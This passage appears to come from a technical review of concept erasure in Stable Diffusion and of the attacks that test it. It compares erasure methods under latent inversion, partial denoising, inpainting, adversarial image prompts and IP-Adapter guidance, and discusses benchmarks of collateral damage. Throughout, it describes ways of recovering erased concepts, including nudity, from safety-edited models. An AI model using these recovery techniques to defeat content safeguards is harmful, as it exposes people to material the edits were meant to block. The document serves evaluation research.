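Stable Diffusion's latents have 16,384 entries. For random noise, the squared length $\|z\|^2$ averages 16,384, so the NLL averages about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. Closeness to this range is a more useful measure of the inverted latents than a low NLL. The all-zeros latent has the lowest NLL, but the model generates poor images from it because training almost never involves such inputs.

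Rusanovsky and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least total shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. Let $E$ be the NLLs of latents for the erased concept, $R$ those for the COCO photographs, and $N$ those of random noise. The relative distance is

$$d = \frac{\text{EMD}(E,N)}{\text{EMD}(R,N)}$$

A method that made churches hard to reach while leaving other pictures alone would raise the numerator and hence $d$. The results for models that had supposedly forgotten nudity look quite different:

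| Nudity erased | Distance, concept images | Distance, COCO photographs | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 287.0 | 210.1 | 1.37 |
| ESD | 281.7 | 194.9 | 1.45 |
| UCE | 263.8 | 192.6 | 1.37 |
| SalUn | 408.5 | 294.4 | 1.39 |
| Scissorhands | 2,090.3 | 2,603.4 | 0.80 |
| EraseDiff | 1,565.2 | 2,896.0 | 0.54 |

The ratio of the distance for concept images to the distance for unrelated photographs is 1.37 (287.0/210.1) for the unedited model and 0.54 (1,565.2/2,896.0) for EraseDiff. Both distances grew under EraseDiff, by a factor of about 5 for the concept images and about 14 for the unrelated photographs, so the lower ratio doesn't show that nudity became easier to reach. Scissorhands follows the same pattern, with factors of about 7 and 12. In these two models, latents for almost any picture have moved far outside the usual range, which suggests general damage rather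 than selective forgetting.

SalUn raised both distances by about 40%, so its ratio barely changed. ESD has the highest ratio in the table, but its concept distance is slightly lower than the unedited model's. Its ratio rose because its distance for unrelated photographs fell more than its concept distance did. The detector found nudity in 100% of the regenerated pictures for every method and for the unedited model, which is consistent with this reading.

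The large increases don't appear in the object models. For churches, the relative distances range from 1.78 for SalUn to 2.17 for Scissorhands, compared with 2.06 for the unedited model. The classifier recognised a church in 96% of reconstructions in every case. SalUn still raised the distance for unrelated photographs by 58%.

The clearest sign of selective change is from Scissorhands on tench. The concept distance rose from 111.0 to 264.7, while the distance for unrelated photographs rose only from 212.7 to 256.4, doubling the ratio between them from 0.52 to 1.03. Recognition was still 76%, compared with 78% for the unedited model. For garbage trucks, the same method lowered the ratio from 1.98 to 1.05.

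Only a change from the unedited model's ratio can count as an effect of erasure. Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that values below 1 indicate erasure through a text proxy, but the unedited model already scored 0.52 on tench.

The printed distances also need caution. The paper gives them in thousands, so 287.0 means 287,000, which is hard to reconcile with NLLs of about 23,000. It also reports a distance of only 269.1 between EraseDiff's concept images and the COCO photographs, although their distances from random noise differ by more than 1,300, which is impossible for a true distance. Large differences within a column may still be meaningful if the same calculation produced all the values, but small differences in the ratios deserve little weight.

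When the researchers repeated the nudity test with another inversion method, the detector flagged 86% of SalUn's reconstructions, compared with 99% for the unedited model and 97% for Scissorhands. SalUn's reconstructions were also less accurate. These results are a small sign of resistance, but they could come from SalUn's wider effect on other images.

### Many latents for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues argue that full erasure may be intractable because each picture has many possible starting latents. They found at least ten distinct latents for each of five pictures per concept. In one case, the distances from these latents to the one found by direct inversion averaged 152 and varied little. The latents are not small variations on one solution, since two independent random latents would be about $\sqrt{2\times16{,}384}\approx181$ apart.

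Much of this variety probably comes from the decoder, which none of the image-trained methods here changes. The procedure first searches for different compressed latents that the decoder turns into nearly the same picture, then inverts each of them through the denoiser. The unedited model also has nearly the same spread as the edited ones, so the existence of many latents is better evidence about Stable Diffusion's design than about whether erasure worked.

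### Text-free inversion of the image-trained models

*TINA+* tests twelve erasure methods, using an empty prompt throughout. For each edited model, it inverts 50 pictures per object, runs the same model forwards from the resulting latents, and classifies the output with ResNet-50. The table compares these results with the average recovery rate over the same four objects for UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompt search mentioned earlier.

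| Method | Church | Garbage truck | Parachute | Tench | Average | Average, prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 90% | 74% | 84% | 64% | 78% | 50.5% |
| STEREO | 78% | 66% | 80% | 66% | 72.5% | 6% |
| SalUn | 90% | 78% | 90% | 72% | 82.5% | 49% |
| EraseDiff | 94% | 76% | 90% | 78% | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Scissorhands | 90% | 84% | 90% | 80% | 86% | 10% |

The three image-trained methods, each tested on four objects, have higher recovery rates than ESD in ten of the twelve comparisons and tie in the other two. Some gaps are only one or two pictures, so the results don't establish that image-trained erasure is worse, but they are strong evidence against the expectation that it resists inversion better. STEREO, which is text-keyed, has the lowest average recovery rate.

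Scissorhands is the clearest example of a method whose resistance to prompts does not extend to inversion. The prompt search recovered only 10% of its erased objects, while inversion recovered 86%. This would be expected if its repair stage kept the object forgotten under the concept's prompt but restored the model's ability to draw it without the prompt. The losses of SalUn and EraseDiff also leave the unconditional prediction unconstrained.

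*TINA+* doesn't report object results for the unedited model, which would show how much recovery is possible. Rusanovsky and colleagues collected their pictures under the same protocol, so their reconstructions are a rough substitute. For the unedited model, the classifier recognised 96% of churches, 82% of garbage trucks, 96% of parachutes and 78% of tench. The image-trained models come close to these rates, and Scissorhands slightly exceeds two of them. The two inversion methods differ, so gaps of a few points are hard to interpret.

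The problem also occurs in PixArt, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. After ESD erased parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced none, but inversion recovered them in 42 of 50 cases. That experiment didn't include any image-trained methods.

### SalUn's nudity results

SalUn does better in the nudity results in *TINA+*, where its recovery rate under inversion is 73.7%, the lowest of the eight methods tested, compared with 86.4% for ESD. The prompt-based attacks succeeded at most 15.5% of the time.

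That advantage disappears under the stricter judge that Xiang and colleagues used for VisualErase. They compared SalUn with ESD, STEREO and the unedited model on the same set of attacks.

| Nudity recovered | Highest rate among six text-based attacks | Text-free inversion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 70.5% | 42.4% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 46.5% | 39.0% | 13.6 |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 47.5% | 15.7 |
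| SalUn | 0% | 47.5% | 31.1 |

SalUn blocked all six text-based attacks but showed no sign of resisting inversion, where its recovery rate was slightly higher than the unedited model's. That gap is about six pictures if the test used 118, as the percentages imply, which is too small to show that SalUn made nudity easier to recover.

The two papers' scores aren't comparable because they depend so much on the judge. When Rusanovsky and colleagues used only a detector, it found nudity in all of the unedited model's reconstructions. SalUn's 73.7% could therefore be a real reduction by that kind of measure, though Rusanovsky and colleagues used a different inversion method. The stricter judge shows no reduction. SalUn's FID of 31.1 also suggests that general damage to the model may explain part of its perfect score against text prompts.

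### What an untrained network can reproduce

If exact inversion reproduces a picture by cancellation, it should also work on an untrained network. *TINA+* tested this by inverting 50 Van Gogh pictures and 50 pictures of Taylor Swift with a randomly initialised denoiser, so that any recovery was a false positive.

| Inversion method, random network | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
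| With the fixed-point correction | 60% | 88% |
| Also starting from a noised copy of the picture | 28% | 60% |
| Also penalising low energy | 0% | 0% |

The row with the fixed-point correction is the original TINA method, which had been presented as proof that erased models keep their visual knowledge. On a network with no knowledge, it recovered Van Gogh's style 60% of the time, the same rate the improved test later gave for ESD. Success with the original method therefore can't establish that a concept survived erasure.

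This can happen, for example, if the untrained denoiser predicts zero noise for every input. Each inversion step then only multiplies the latent by $\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}$, which shrinks its values. The supposed noise at the end is a faint copy of the picture, and sampling recovers the picture by scaling the values back up, with no contribution from the network. If $\alpha_T$ is 0.1, an entry of 1.0 shrinks to 0.1 and then returns to 1.0.

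A real diffusion process replaces the picture with noise as it goes, so the latent's length should approach that of random noise. *TINA+* uses this as a check. It defines the energy of a latent as its squared length, $S_t = \|z_t\|^2$. If one noises a clean latent $z_0$ in the usual way, the energy has mean and variance

$$m_t = \alpha_t^2\|z_0\|^2 + \sigma_t^2 k,\qquad v_t = 2\sigma_t^4 k + 4\alpha_t^2\sigma_t^2\|z_0\|^2$$

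and the score $(S_t-m_t)/\sqrt{v_t}$ gives the number of standard deviations between the observed energy and the expected one. If the picture's latent has an energy of 12,000 and $\alpha_T$ is 0.1, the faint copy has an energy of 120. The expected value is about 16,340 and the standard deviation about 181, so the copy falls roughly 90 standard deviations short. On the random network, the measured energy did fall far below the expected level, and it decreased over steps where it should have increased.

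The improved method adds a penalty to its search whenever the energy falls below the expected level by more than a set tolerance. It doesn't penalise excess energy, since the failure the researchers observed was collapse. It also skips the least noisy steps, where the check is oversensitive, by starting from a lightly noised copy of the picture. On the unedited Stable Diffusion model, the energy followed the expected path closely enough that the penalty stayed inactive.

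### How far the energy check answers the objection

The check removes every false positive in this control, so the faint-copy trick alone doesn't explain the later results. This improves on counting reconstructions, but the check measures only the latent's length, which many different patterns share. For example, a latent with entries of +1 inside the outline of a church and −1 everywhere else plainly contains a church, yet its energy (squared length) is exactly 16,384, the average for random noise.

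The likelihood used by Rusanovsky and colleagues has the same limitation, because at the starting latent it is half the energy plus a constant. Both groups are making nearly the same check, so their results aren't two independent confirmations that the latents look like noise.

*TINA+* offers some evidence about patterns in the latents. When the researchers plotted starting latents for the four objects in two dimensions, the latents didn't group by object, but the features inside the denoiser did. The first result makes an obvious outline in the latents less likely, though a two-dimensional plot can miss much of the structure in each latent's 16,384 numbers. The second is harder to interpret because the latents for each object went through a different edited model, so the groups might reflect differences between the models rather than any remaining information about churches or tench.

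In a different test of the limits of inversion, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result on a model from which churches had supposedly been erased. The model reproduced the shuffled picture with a PSNR (a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy) of only 15 decibels, compared with 26.3 for the intact church, so the squared error was about 13 times larger.

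The starting latents also differed, with an NLL of 23,050 for the intact church and 23,890 for the shuffled one. The difference is less than 4%, but random latents vary so little that the first value is about two standard deviations below their average and the second about seven above it. The likelihood check can therefore detect an unnatural picture even when inversion partly reproduces it. However, this test used only one picture, and it used scrambled patches rather than a natural object that the model has never learned.

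A trained model that never saw the concept would be a better control than a random network or a shuffled picture. One could train a generator on buildings without churches, then invert church pictures with the same method. A good denoiser might well reproduce them from what it learned about walls, windows and sky. If it recovered 90% of churches, the same score for SalUn would be no evidence that erasure had failed to match retraining, but if it recovered only 20%, a 90% score for SalUn would be strong evidence of that failure.

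Rusanovsky and colleagues wouldn't count such a recovery as a false positive, because they define memory as the ability to generate an image, whether through training examples or generalisation. That definition works if the goal is for the model never to draw a church. But machine unlearning more often aims to match a model retrained without the data, and for that goal the missing control matters a great deal.

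There is good evidence that inversion doesn't automatically recover an erased concept from every working generator. The VisualErase model trained with an empty prompt reduced Van Gogh recovery to 0%, while its ordinary pictures stayed close to the original model's quality. The test can therefore distinguish between erasure methods, even though a given recovery rate doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of knowledge. The 0% is weaker evidence that no suitable latent exists, since the search may have failed to find one.

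A successful inversion also returns a picture that the tester already had. Reproducing one church shows that the edited model can still turn a noise-like latent into that picture, but it doesn't show that the model can draw new churches. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* finds ten latents per picture, but they all lead back to the same picture. Finding the latents on the original model and then testing them on the edited one would at least stop the search from adapting to the edited weights. Weng and colleagues did this for three text-keyed methods, and doing it for SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands would give a cleaner comparison than any of the scores above.

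## Tests with image prompts, partly denoised images and masked images

Inversion checks whether an edited model can reproduce a picture the tester already has. Other tests supply only part of the visual information and check whether the model can complete it. The tester can supply a latent that the unedited model has partly denoised, the surroundings of a masked region, a starting picture with noise added, or an image embedding that an extra network, called an adapter, feeds into the denoiser. These inputs contain very different amounts of the concept. If the input already contains most of a church, a church in the output is weak evidence that the edited model can generate one itself.

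Lu and colleagues ran the most systematic tests of this kind, comparing two methods that train on concept images, gradient ascent and task vectors, with five text-based methods on the same 13 erased concepts.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues propose that erasure can work in two ways. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from the concept when someone asks for it, but leaves the model's knowledge of the concept in place. Destruction-based removal makes the concept less likely and leaves the guidance alone. In the published version of the paper, Lu and colleagues define destruction more specifically than in the preprint, as lowering the concept's unconditional likelihood, for example the probability of generating a church when there is no prompt.

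Bayes' rule gives each mechanism its own term:

$$p(x|c) \propto p(x)\,p(c|x)$$

$p(x)$ is the probability that the model generates an image $x$ without a prompt, and $p(c|x)$ is how strongly the model associates that image with the prompt $c$. For pictures of churches, destruction lowers $p(x)$ and avoidance lowers $p(c|x)$.

Suppose a model with no prompt draws a church 1% of the time and a barn 1% of the time, and associates the word "church" with churches at a strength of 0.9 and with barns at 0.05. If nothing else matches the word, about 95% of its pictures for the prompt "church" show churches. Avoidance might cut the 0.9 to 0.001, and destruction might cut the 1% to 0.001%. Either way, the prompt then produces a church about 2% of the time. With an empty prompt, the model still draws churches 1% of the time after avoidance, but almost never after destruction.

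The hypothesis is that image-trained erasure destroys a concept, whereas text-keyed erasure only makes the model avoid it. Counting the churches a model generates from the prompt "church" can't distinguish these two mechanisms.

Lu and colleagues sort methods by how they behave across several tests. UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u mostly fit the avoidance category, and gradient ascent fits destruction. Task vectors and STEREO fit avoidance in some tests and destruction in others. As erasure got stronger, images from gradient ascent and task vectors moved steadily further from the original concept, as measured by the distance between CLIP embeddings, while ESD's moved away early and then changed little.

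### Finishing an image that the unedited model began

In the completion test, the unedited model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps from the concept's prompt, and the edited model runs the rest. For objects, ResNet-50 then checks whether the finished picture shows the concept.

After five steps the latent looks like noise, but it already holds a rough layout, such as a pale tower on dark ground, with no windows or stonework. On Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, $\alpha_t$ is then roughly 0.13 and $\sigma_t$ about 0.99, so an entry that would end at 1.0 contributes only 0.13, far less than the noise. But if a patch of 10 × 10 entries shares that value, as part of a wall or sky might, averaging over the patch keeps the 0.13 and reduces the noise to about 0.1. After ten steps $\alpha_t$ is about 0.2, and somewhat smaller shapes stand out from the noise.

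The table gives the recognition rates for this test and for the masked pictures discussed below. RECE is a text-keyed method that extends UCE by repeatedly finding and removing embeddings that could bring the concept back.

| | Prompt alone | Begun for 5 steps | Begun for 10 steps | Masked picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 78.0% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 69.1% |
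| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 68.2% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 69.1% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 68.5% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 63.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 66.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 61.7% |

A rough layout brings back a third or more of the erased objects with most text-keyed methods, but almost none with gradient ascent or task vectors. Resistance to prompt attacks gives little protection here, as RECE's results show. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompt search recovered concepts erased by RECE in only 7.2% of cases, compared with 26.8% for UCE, but the two methods have similar results after five steps. STEREO resists recovery after five steps but not after ten.

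UCE's figures are a useful baseline because Lu and colleagues redirected each concept to an empty prompt in these runs, so the edited model should treat "church" roughly as if the word were absent. Its 42.7% is therefore an estimate of how often the original denoiser completes the object from the layout, with little help from the text. ESD-x and RECE score only slightly lower, so their edits seem to do little more than remove the word's influence.

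ESD's weakness here may come from training on latents that the edited model itself generates, which should contain fewer churches as erasure proceeds. Late in training, ESD therefore rarely trained on latents like those in the completion test. Gradient ascent uses a fixed set of pictures, so it trains on noised churches throughout.

General damage explains only part of gradient ascent's low score. Recognition of unrelated concepts was 52.2% after gradient ascent and 75.0% after UCE. If gradient ascent had made every object harder to draw in the same proportion, it should have finished about 30% of the objects after five steps (42.7% × 52.2/75.0), but it finished 1.1%. The loss of ability is therefore concentrated on the erased concept, which the learned-embedding results alone couldn't establish.

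That still isn't destruction as the published paper defines it, because the edited model completes the image using the concept's original prompt. Gradient ascent trained the model on almost exactly this input, so the model could score near zero even if its unconditional prediction on the same latents had barely changed.

Running the completion test with an empty prompt would come much closer to measuring the unconditional likelihood. This would be especially informative for SalUn and EraseDiff. They might do as well as gradient ascent when given the concept's prompt, since their losses also apply to noised concept images with that prompt, but their inversion results suggest they would do much worse without it.

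### Filling in a masked region

For the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues cut a box out of the centre of a picture of the concept and had the edited model fill it in. The box covers about 19% of the picture.

The recognition rates differ little between the methods. Gradient ascent scores 7.4 points below UCE and task vectors 2.3 points below, whereas in the completion test both were about 40 points below after five steps. The surroundings may revive a concept that had seemed to be gone, but they may also raise the scores directly, because ResNet-50 classifies the whole picture, including the 81% that the edited model didn't draw. It may still classify a church with a grey square in the middle as a church, so the surroundings could account for most of the 61.7% that gradient ascent scores. Classifying the masked pictures before any model fills them would show how much of each rate comes from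 the surroundings alone.

The CLIP score is a better guide because Lu and colleagues computed it only inside the box:

| | CLIP score inside the box |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 29.5 |
| UCE | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 26.8 |
| RECE | 26.3 |
| Task vector | 25.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 |
| ESD-u | 23.9 |
| STEREO | 22.7 |

On this measure the two image-trained methods rank in the middle, and ESD-u leaves less of the concept than either. The standard deviations are mostly between 2 and 3 points, so the order of neighbouring methods isn't reliable. The results don't show the wide gap seen in the completion test.

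In the sample images, the gradient ascent and STEREO models generate little that is meaningful in the masked box, but the task-vector model fills in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Lu and colleagues count this as evidence that knowledge remains, since the task-vector method resists learned embeddings. This evidence is weak for a painter's style, though, because four fifths of the canvas is visible and self-attention lets the model use its colours and brushwork to fill in the rest. A model trained without any Van Gogh paintings might produce something similar.

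How to interpret a success also depends on how much of the object the box hides. If the box hides a whole golf ball, only grass is left in view, so the model has to produce a new ball from the prompt and its weights. The model may only need to continue a wall if the object is a church that extends well beyond the box on every side. An average over many concepts combines results from both cases.

### Changing the route instead of the starting point

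Lu and colleagues also tried to recover concepts without supplying an image. They added extra random noise after each denoising step, so that the sampler could reach a wider range of latents, and used CLIP to choose the best of 24 pictures. This recovered 30.7% of objects from ESD-x, 27.7% from ESD-u, 21.9% from UCE, 13.0% from RECE and 11.0% from task vectors, but only 2.7% from gradient ascent and 1.1% from STEREO.

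Picking the best of 24 pictures inflates these rates. But a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, used on its own, recovered the concept 20.4% of the time from ESD-x, 16.9% from UCE and 13.0% from ESD-u, compared with close to 0% for the deterministic sampler. The apparent success of these three erasure methods therefore depends partly on the evaluator's choice of sampler.

Since these tests supply no picture, whatever reappears must come from the model and its prompt. The published version adds a test in which Lu and colleagues train a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy latents, then use its gradient to steer each denoising step towards the concept. This brought out traces of concepts in models that had resisted the other tests. However, the classifier has learned what churches look like, and its gradient passes some of that information to the sampler at every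 step, so the traces may not come entirely from the model and its prompt.

### Starting from a noised picture

Stable Diffusion can also start from a complete picture with noise added, the SDEdit procedure that Park and colleagues used to make training pairs for DUO. Unlike an inverted latent, a noised picture isn't fitted to the edited model, because adding the noise requires only random numbers. The noised picture resembles a partly denoised latent, but the tester chooses both the picture and the amount of noise.

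The significance of a successful recovery depends on the amount of noise. With little noise, a competent denoiser could restore a picture of a church even if the concept had been fully erased. With as much noise as remains after five steps of the completion test, the model has to supply everything except the layout. A recovery rate therefore means little without the noise level and a control, such as what the unedited model produces from the same noised picture when prompted for a barn.

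Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, attacked ten erasure methods with image prompts. Their attack, Recall, starts from one reference picture of the concept and searches for an altered version that, given alongside the ordinary text prompt, makes the edited model generate the concept again. They tested it on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The ten methods include ESD, UCE, RECE and Receler, but not Selective Amnesia, SalUn, EraseDiff or Scissorhands.

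The simpler inputs they used for comparison help to interpret the attack. On one set of nudity prompts, averaged over the ten methods, the recovery rates were:

| Input | Nudity recovered |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 24.3% |
| Reference picture alone | 9.0% |
| Text with a random starting image | 10.5% |
| Text with the reference picture | 27.7% |
| Text with the altered picture | 80.8% |

Starting from a random image lowers recovery below that of text alone, to 10.5%. The reference picture adds about 17 points to that baseline, though only 3.4 points to text alone. For other concepts, an unaltered picture added to the text can be enough. Together they recovered parachutes in about 69% of cases. A parachute is a large, simple shape against an open sky, so its layout may survive a lot of noise.

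With the altered picture, average recovery ranged from 73.4% to 97.4% across the tasks, and even the most resistant method failed on about 60% of these nudity prompts. Liu and colleagues' attack, Recall, beat UnlearnDiffAtk's prompt search by 37.2 points on one task but by only 0.2 on another, so using images isn't always much more effective. Recall also tries each prompt many times and stops at the first success, while a plain prompt presumably gets one try.

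The concept in the outputs could come from the model or from the reference picture. Liu and colleagues argue that it comes from the model, because the outputs are about as varied as those from text alone and much more varied than those from the picture alone. They used only one reference picture for each task, so it can't have supplied all the different scenes. But the prompts and the noise could have produced the varied scenes while the concept itself still came from the picture. Repeating the attack on a model that never learned the concept would show whether the picture is enough to produce it.

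Recall also keeps the original prompt, which names the concept in the object tests. It therefore tests the kind of input that SalUn's and EraseDiff's losses constrain, a noised concept image with the concept's prompt, except that the search can move the latent away from anything seen in training. A failure there would count more against those methods than a failure under an empty prompt, because they were trained for those conditions.

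### Image prompts through an adapter

An adapter adds the picture as guidance without changing the latent. The most relevant adapter here is *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), because it works with an existing text-to-image model while leaving that model's weights unchanged.

CLIP's image encoder first summarises the picture in one embedding. A small network turns the embedding into four vectors, $c_i$, of the same size as the text vectors, and every cross-attention layer gains a second set of keys and values for them:

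$$\text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V + \lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V'$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-attention to the text. The second uses the same queries $Q$, with new keys $K' = W'_K c_i$ and values $V' = W'_V c_i$ computed from the picture. The constant $\lambda$ sets the picture's influence, and at $\lambda = 0$ the adapter has no effect.

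An image prompt conveys the subject and general look of a picture but not its exact layout. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the results resemble the reference picture in content and style but don't closely reproduce its particular subject. The model therefore has to draw far more of the church than it does from a lightly noised or masked picture. If the adapter only passed the picture along, this would make an image prompt an excellent test of what an edited model can still draw.

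Ye and colleagues froze Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained the adapter's 22 million weights on about 10 million captioned pictures. The new matrices $W'_K$ and $W'_V$ started as copies of the unedited model's $W_K$ and $W_V$. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original key and value matrices have 19.2 million weights, so the new matrices make up most of the adapter.

UCE edits only $W_K$ and $W_V$. Attaching the adapter to a UCE model therefore puts back a version of the weights that erasure changed, trained further on pictures that presumably included churches. Suppose cross-attention at one location contributed 0.6 for the word "church" before erasure and 0.1 afterwards. If the adapter adds 0.5 in response to a picture of a church, the later layers receive 0.6 again, most of it from outside the edited model, and can draw a church as before.

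CLIP's encoder is a second outside source of information. Erasure doesn't change the encoder, which has learned from a huge collection of captioned images how churches differ from barns. The embedding would still encode that distinction even if the edited model had lost it.

The adapter can specify a church, but it has only 22 million weights, under 3% of the roughly 860 million in the denoiser, so it depends on the edited layers to render one. If training had removed the ability to form towers and arched windows, the right signal from the adapter might still not produce a church.

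*IP-Adapter* shows that its adapter works, without retraining, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on three models that other people had fine-tuned from version 1.5, so it would probably work on an erased model too. But a model fine-tuned on anime still drew in that style when guided by other pictures, so behaviour trained into the denoiser can persist under an image prompt. An edit to self-attention such as SafeGen's might also persist, while UCE's edit is the easiest to get around.

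The adapter adds its own knowledge, so a successful recovery could come from the adapter, from knowledge left in the edited weights, or from both. A failed recovery would be more informative. If the adapter still worked on pictures of barns but couldn't make the edited model generate a church, the erasure would have held even with the adapter's added knowledge.

### The comparison that is missing

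Literature searches have found no controlled comparison of Selective Amnesia, SalUn, EraseDiff or Scissorhands with text-keyed methods using image prompts given through IP-Adapter. The claim that training on images protects better against image prompts is therefore untested for these four methods, and predictions can only be based on their loss functions.

Those losses give little reason for confidence. When Ye and colleagues use a picture alone, they leave the text empty, so the concept's prompt, under which SalUn and EraseDiff were trained, never appears. Training without a prompt doesn't fully cover this case either. With an image prompt and no text, guidance combines two predictions:

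$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing,c_i)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

VisualErase constrains the model's prediction when it is given neither text nor an image, but not when it is given an image. To work with image prompts, its edit would have to carry over to a kind of guidance that wasn't present in training. That seems plausible when the edit is in self-attention, which processes the latent whatever the guidance, but nobody appears to have measured it.

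A fair comparison would use the same church pictures, with an empty text prompt, and the same adapter on the unedited model and each edited one. It would also include pictures of other things, to check that the adapter still works after the edit. To separate what the adapter has learned from what the model has learned, one could train a second adapter without pictures of churches, starting from the edited model's keys and values instead of the original model's.

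A simpler adapter that *IP-Adapter* tested and rejected would give a partial test of erasure with image prompts. It joins the image vectors to the text vectors and sends both through the model's existing keys and values. *IP-Adapter* rejected it because, after equal training, its images were poorer and followed the reference less closely. Its advantage for testing erasure is that the image prompt would have to pass through the edited cross-attention weights, with no copy of the original weights to replace them.

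## Damage to other images, and relearning the concept

A model that draws everything badly would pass many of the recovery tests described so far, and SalUn, EraseDiff and gradient ascent have all shown signs of general damage. The value of image-trained erasure therefore depends on how much else it removes and whether the concept stays erased after further training.

### What the training pictures share

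Features that most pictures in a forget set share can disappear along with the concept. Suppose each of 100 church pictures has a gradient of 1 on a weight that helps draw churches. Ninety of them also show a blue sky, which gives a gradient of 0.8 on a weight for blue skies, and five show a parked car, which gives the same gradient on a weight for cars. Averaged over the set, the gradients are 1 for churches, 0.72 for blue skies and 0.04 for cars, so training changes the blue-sky weight almost three-quarters as much as the church weight. A retain set of barns and beaches under blue skies would counteract this, but a retain set of indoor scenes wouldn't.

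A narrow retain set can do even more harm, because it protects only the kinds of content in its images. EraseDiff's forget and retain sets for nudity, for example, probably show little besides people. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk et al., 2025) found that an EraseDiff model trained to forget nudity had also lost much of its ability to generate other things and kept generating a clothed person. On COCO captions, its FID was about 233, compared with 17 for the unedited model, and its CLIP score was 17.97, compared with 31.08.

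The narrow training sets are a likely cause of this, though Polowczyk and colleagues don't trace it to the training images. When EraseDiff erased parachutes, churches or garbage trucks, FID stayed between 17.4 and 19.2, and those runs presumably used a retain set with several kinds of object. Training settings probably matter too. Wu and colleagues reported an FID of only 19.55 for the EraseDiff variant that uses a substitute prompt, whereas Polowczyk and colleagues tested weights that another group had published.

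### Forgetting and retention on the same test

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark that can detect this kind of damage. They started with 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial service to redraw each photograph in 60 styles, so every picture has a known object and style. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures, erased one style or object at a time, and used classifiers to check what the model could still draw.

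| | Styles erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Objects erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 65.6 |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% | 182.0 |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 61.1 |
| EraseDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% | 86.7% | 94.0% | 48.5% | 81.4 |
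| Scissorhands | 95.8% | 80.4% | 43.3% | 80.7% | 81.2% | 68.0% | 119.3 |

(The first three columns of results describe models that erased a style, and the next three describe models that erased an object.)

SalUn scores higher than ESD and UCE on every measure of retention, but it erases less. Four of SalUn's authors also worked on the benchmark, so an independent replication would be useful. Scissorhands retains objects poorly after erasing a style, and EraseDiff retains styles poorly after erasing an object. Since every picture of an object also has a style, EraseDiff's forget set may cause some of this loss. But ESD and UCE lose even more styles without using a forget set, so the forget set can't be the whole explanation.

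Zhang and colleagues also tried to erase combinations, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping other dogs and other Van Gogh pictures. ESD erased 91.4% of the targets but kept only 4.9% of other objects in the same style and 14.7% of the same object in other styles. SalUn kept 62.5% and 70.9%, but erased only 42.2% of the targets. EraseDiff was in between on all three measures. It seems harder to erase a concept and keep the others when they have more in common.

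More recent benchmarks leave out most image-trained methods. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods on 33 concepts, including celebrities, artists' styles and cartoon characters. Of the four main image-trained methods, it included only Selective Amnesia, which *UnlearnCanvas* excluded because it takes so much computation. Moon and colleagues measured forgetting by generating images from about 10,000 varied prompts for each concept. They also tested 100 words that CLIP placed close to each concept, to see whether the model could still draw related things.

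| | Erased concept present | Related things drawn correctly | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 64.9% | 59.2% | 13.2 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 14.5 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 13.8 |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% | 15.2 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 13.1% | 32.6 |

Selective Amnesia erases slightly less of the target concept than ESD here and does far more damage to other images. It also took about 500 hours per concept on one GPU, compared with less than two hours for ESD.

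Erasing Pikachu also damaged images of bananas and yellow birds. The model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten attempts before erasure, but in only two after either ESD or Selective Amnesia. The count for yellow birds fell from ten out of ten to eight after ESD, two after Selective Amnesia and one after Receler. Moon and colleagues point to how close bananas and yellow birds are to Pikachu in CLIP's embedding space. Training on pictures of Pikachu can't explain the damage, because Selective Amnesia trains on substitute images and ESD needs no image set.

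UCE has the worst retention in the *UnlearnCanvas* table but the best in Moon and colleagues' Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, perhaps partly because it erased concepts less strongly in the second. The erased style still appeared in 36.3% of UCE's images there, whereas in *UnlearnCanvas* UCE removed the style from 98.4% of images. A weaker edit would leave more of the model intact, so a method's ranking may change with the strength of erasure. *eval-unlearn* (2026) offers a shared pipeline and a public leaderboard that records each run's settings, which should make such differences easier to trace.

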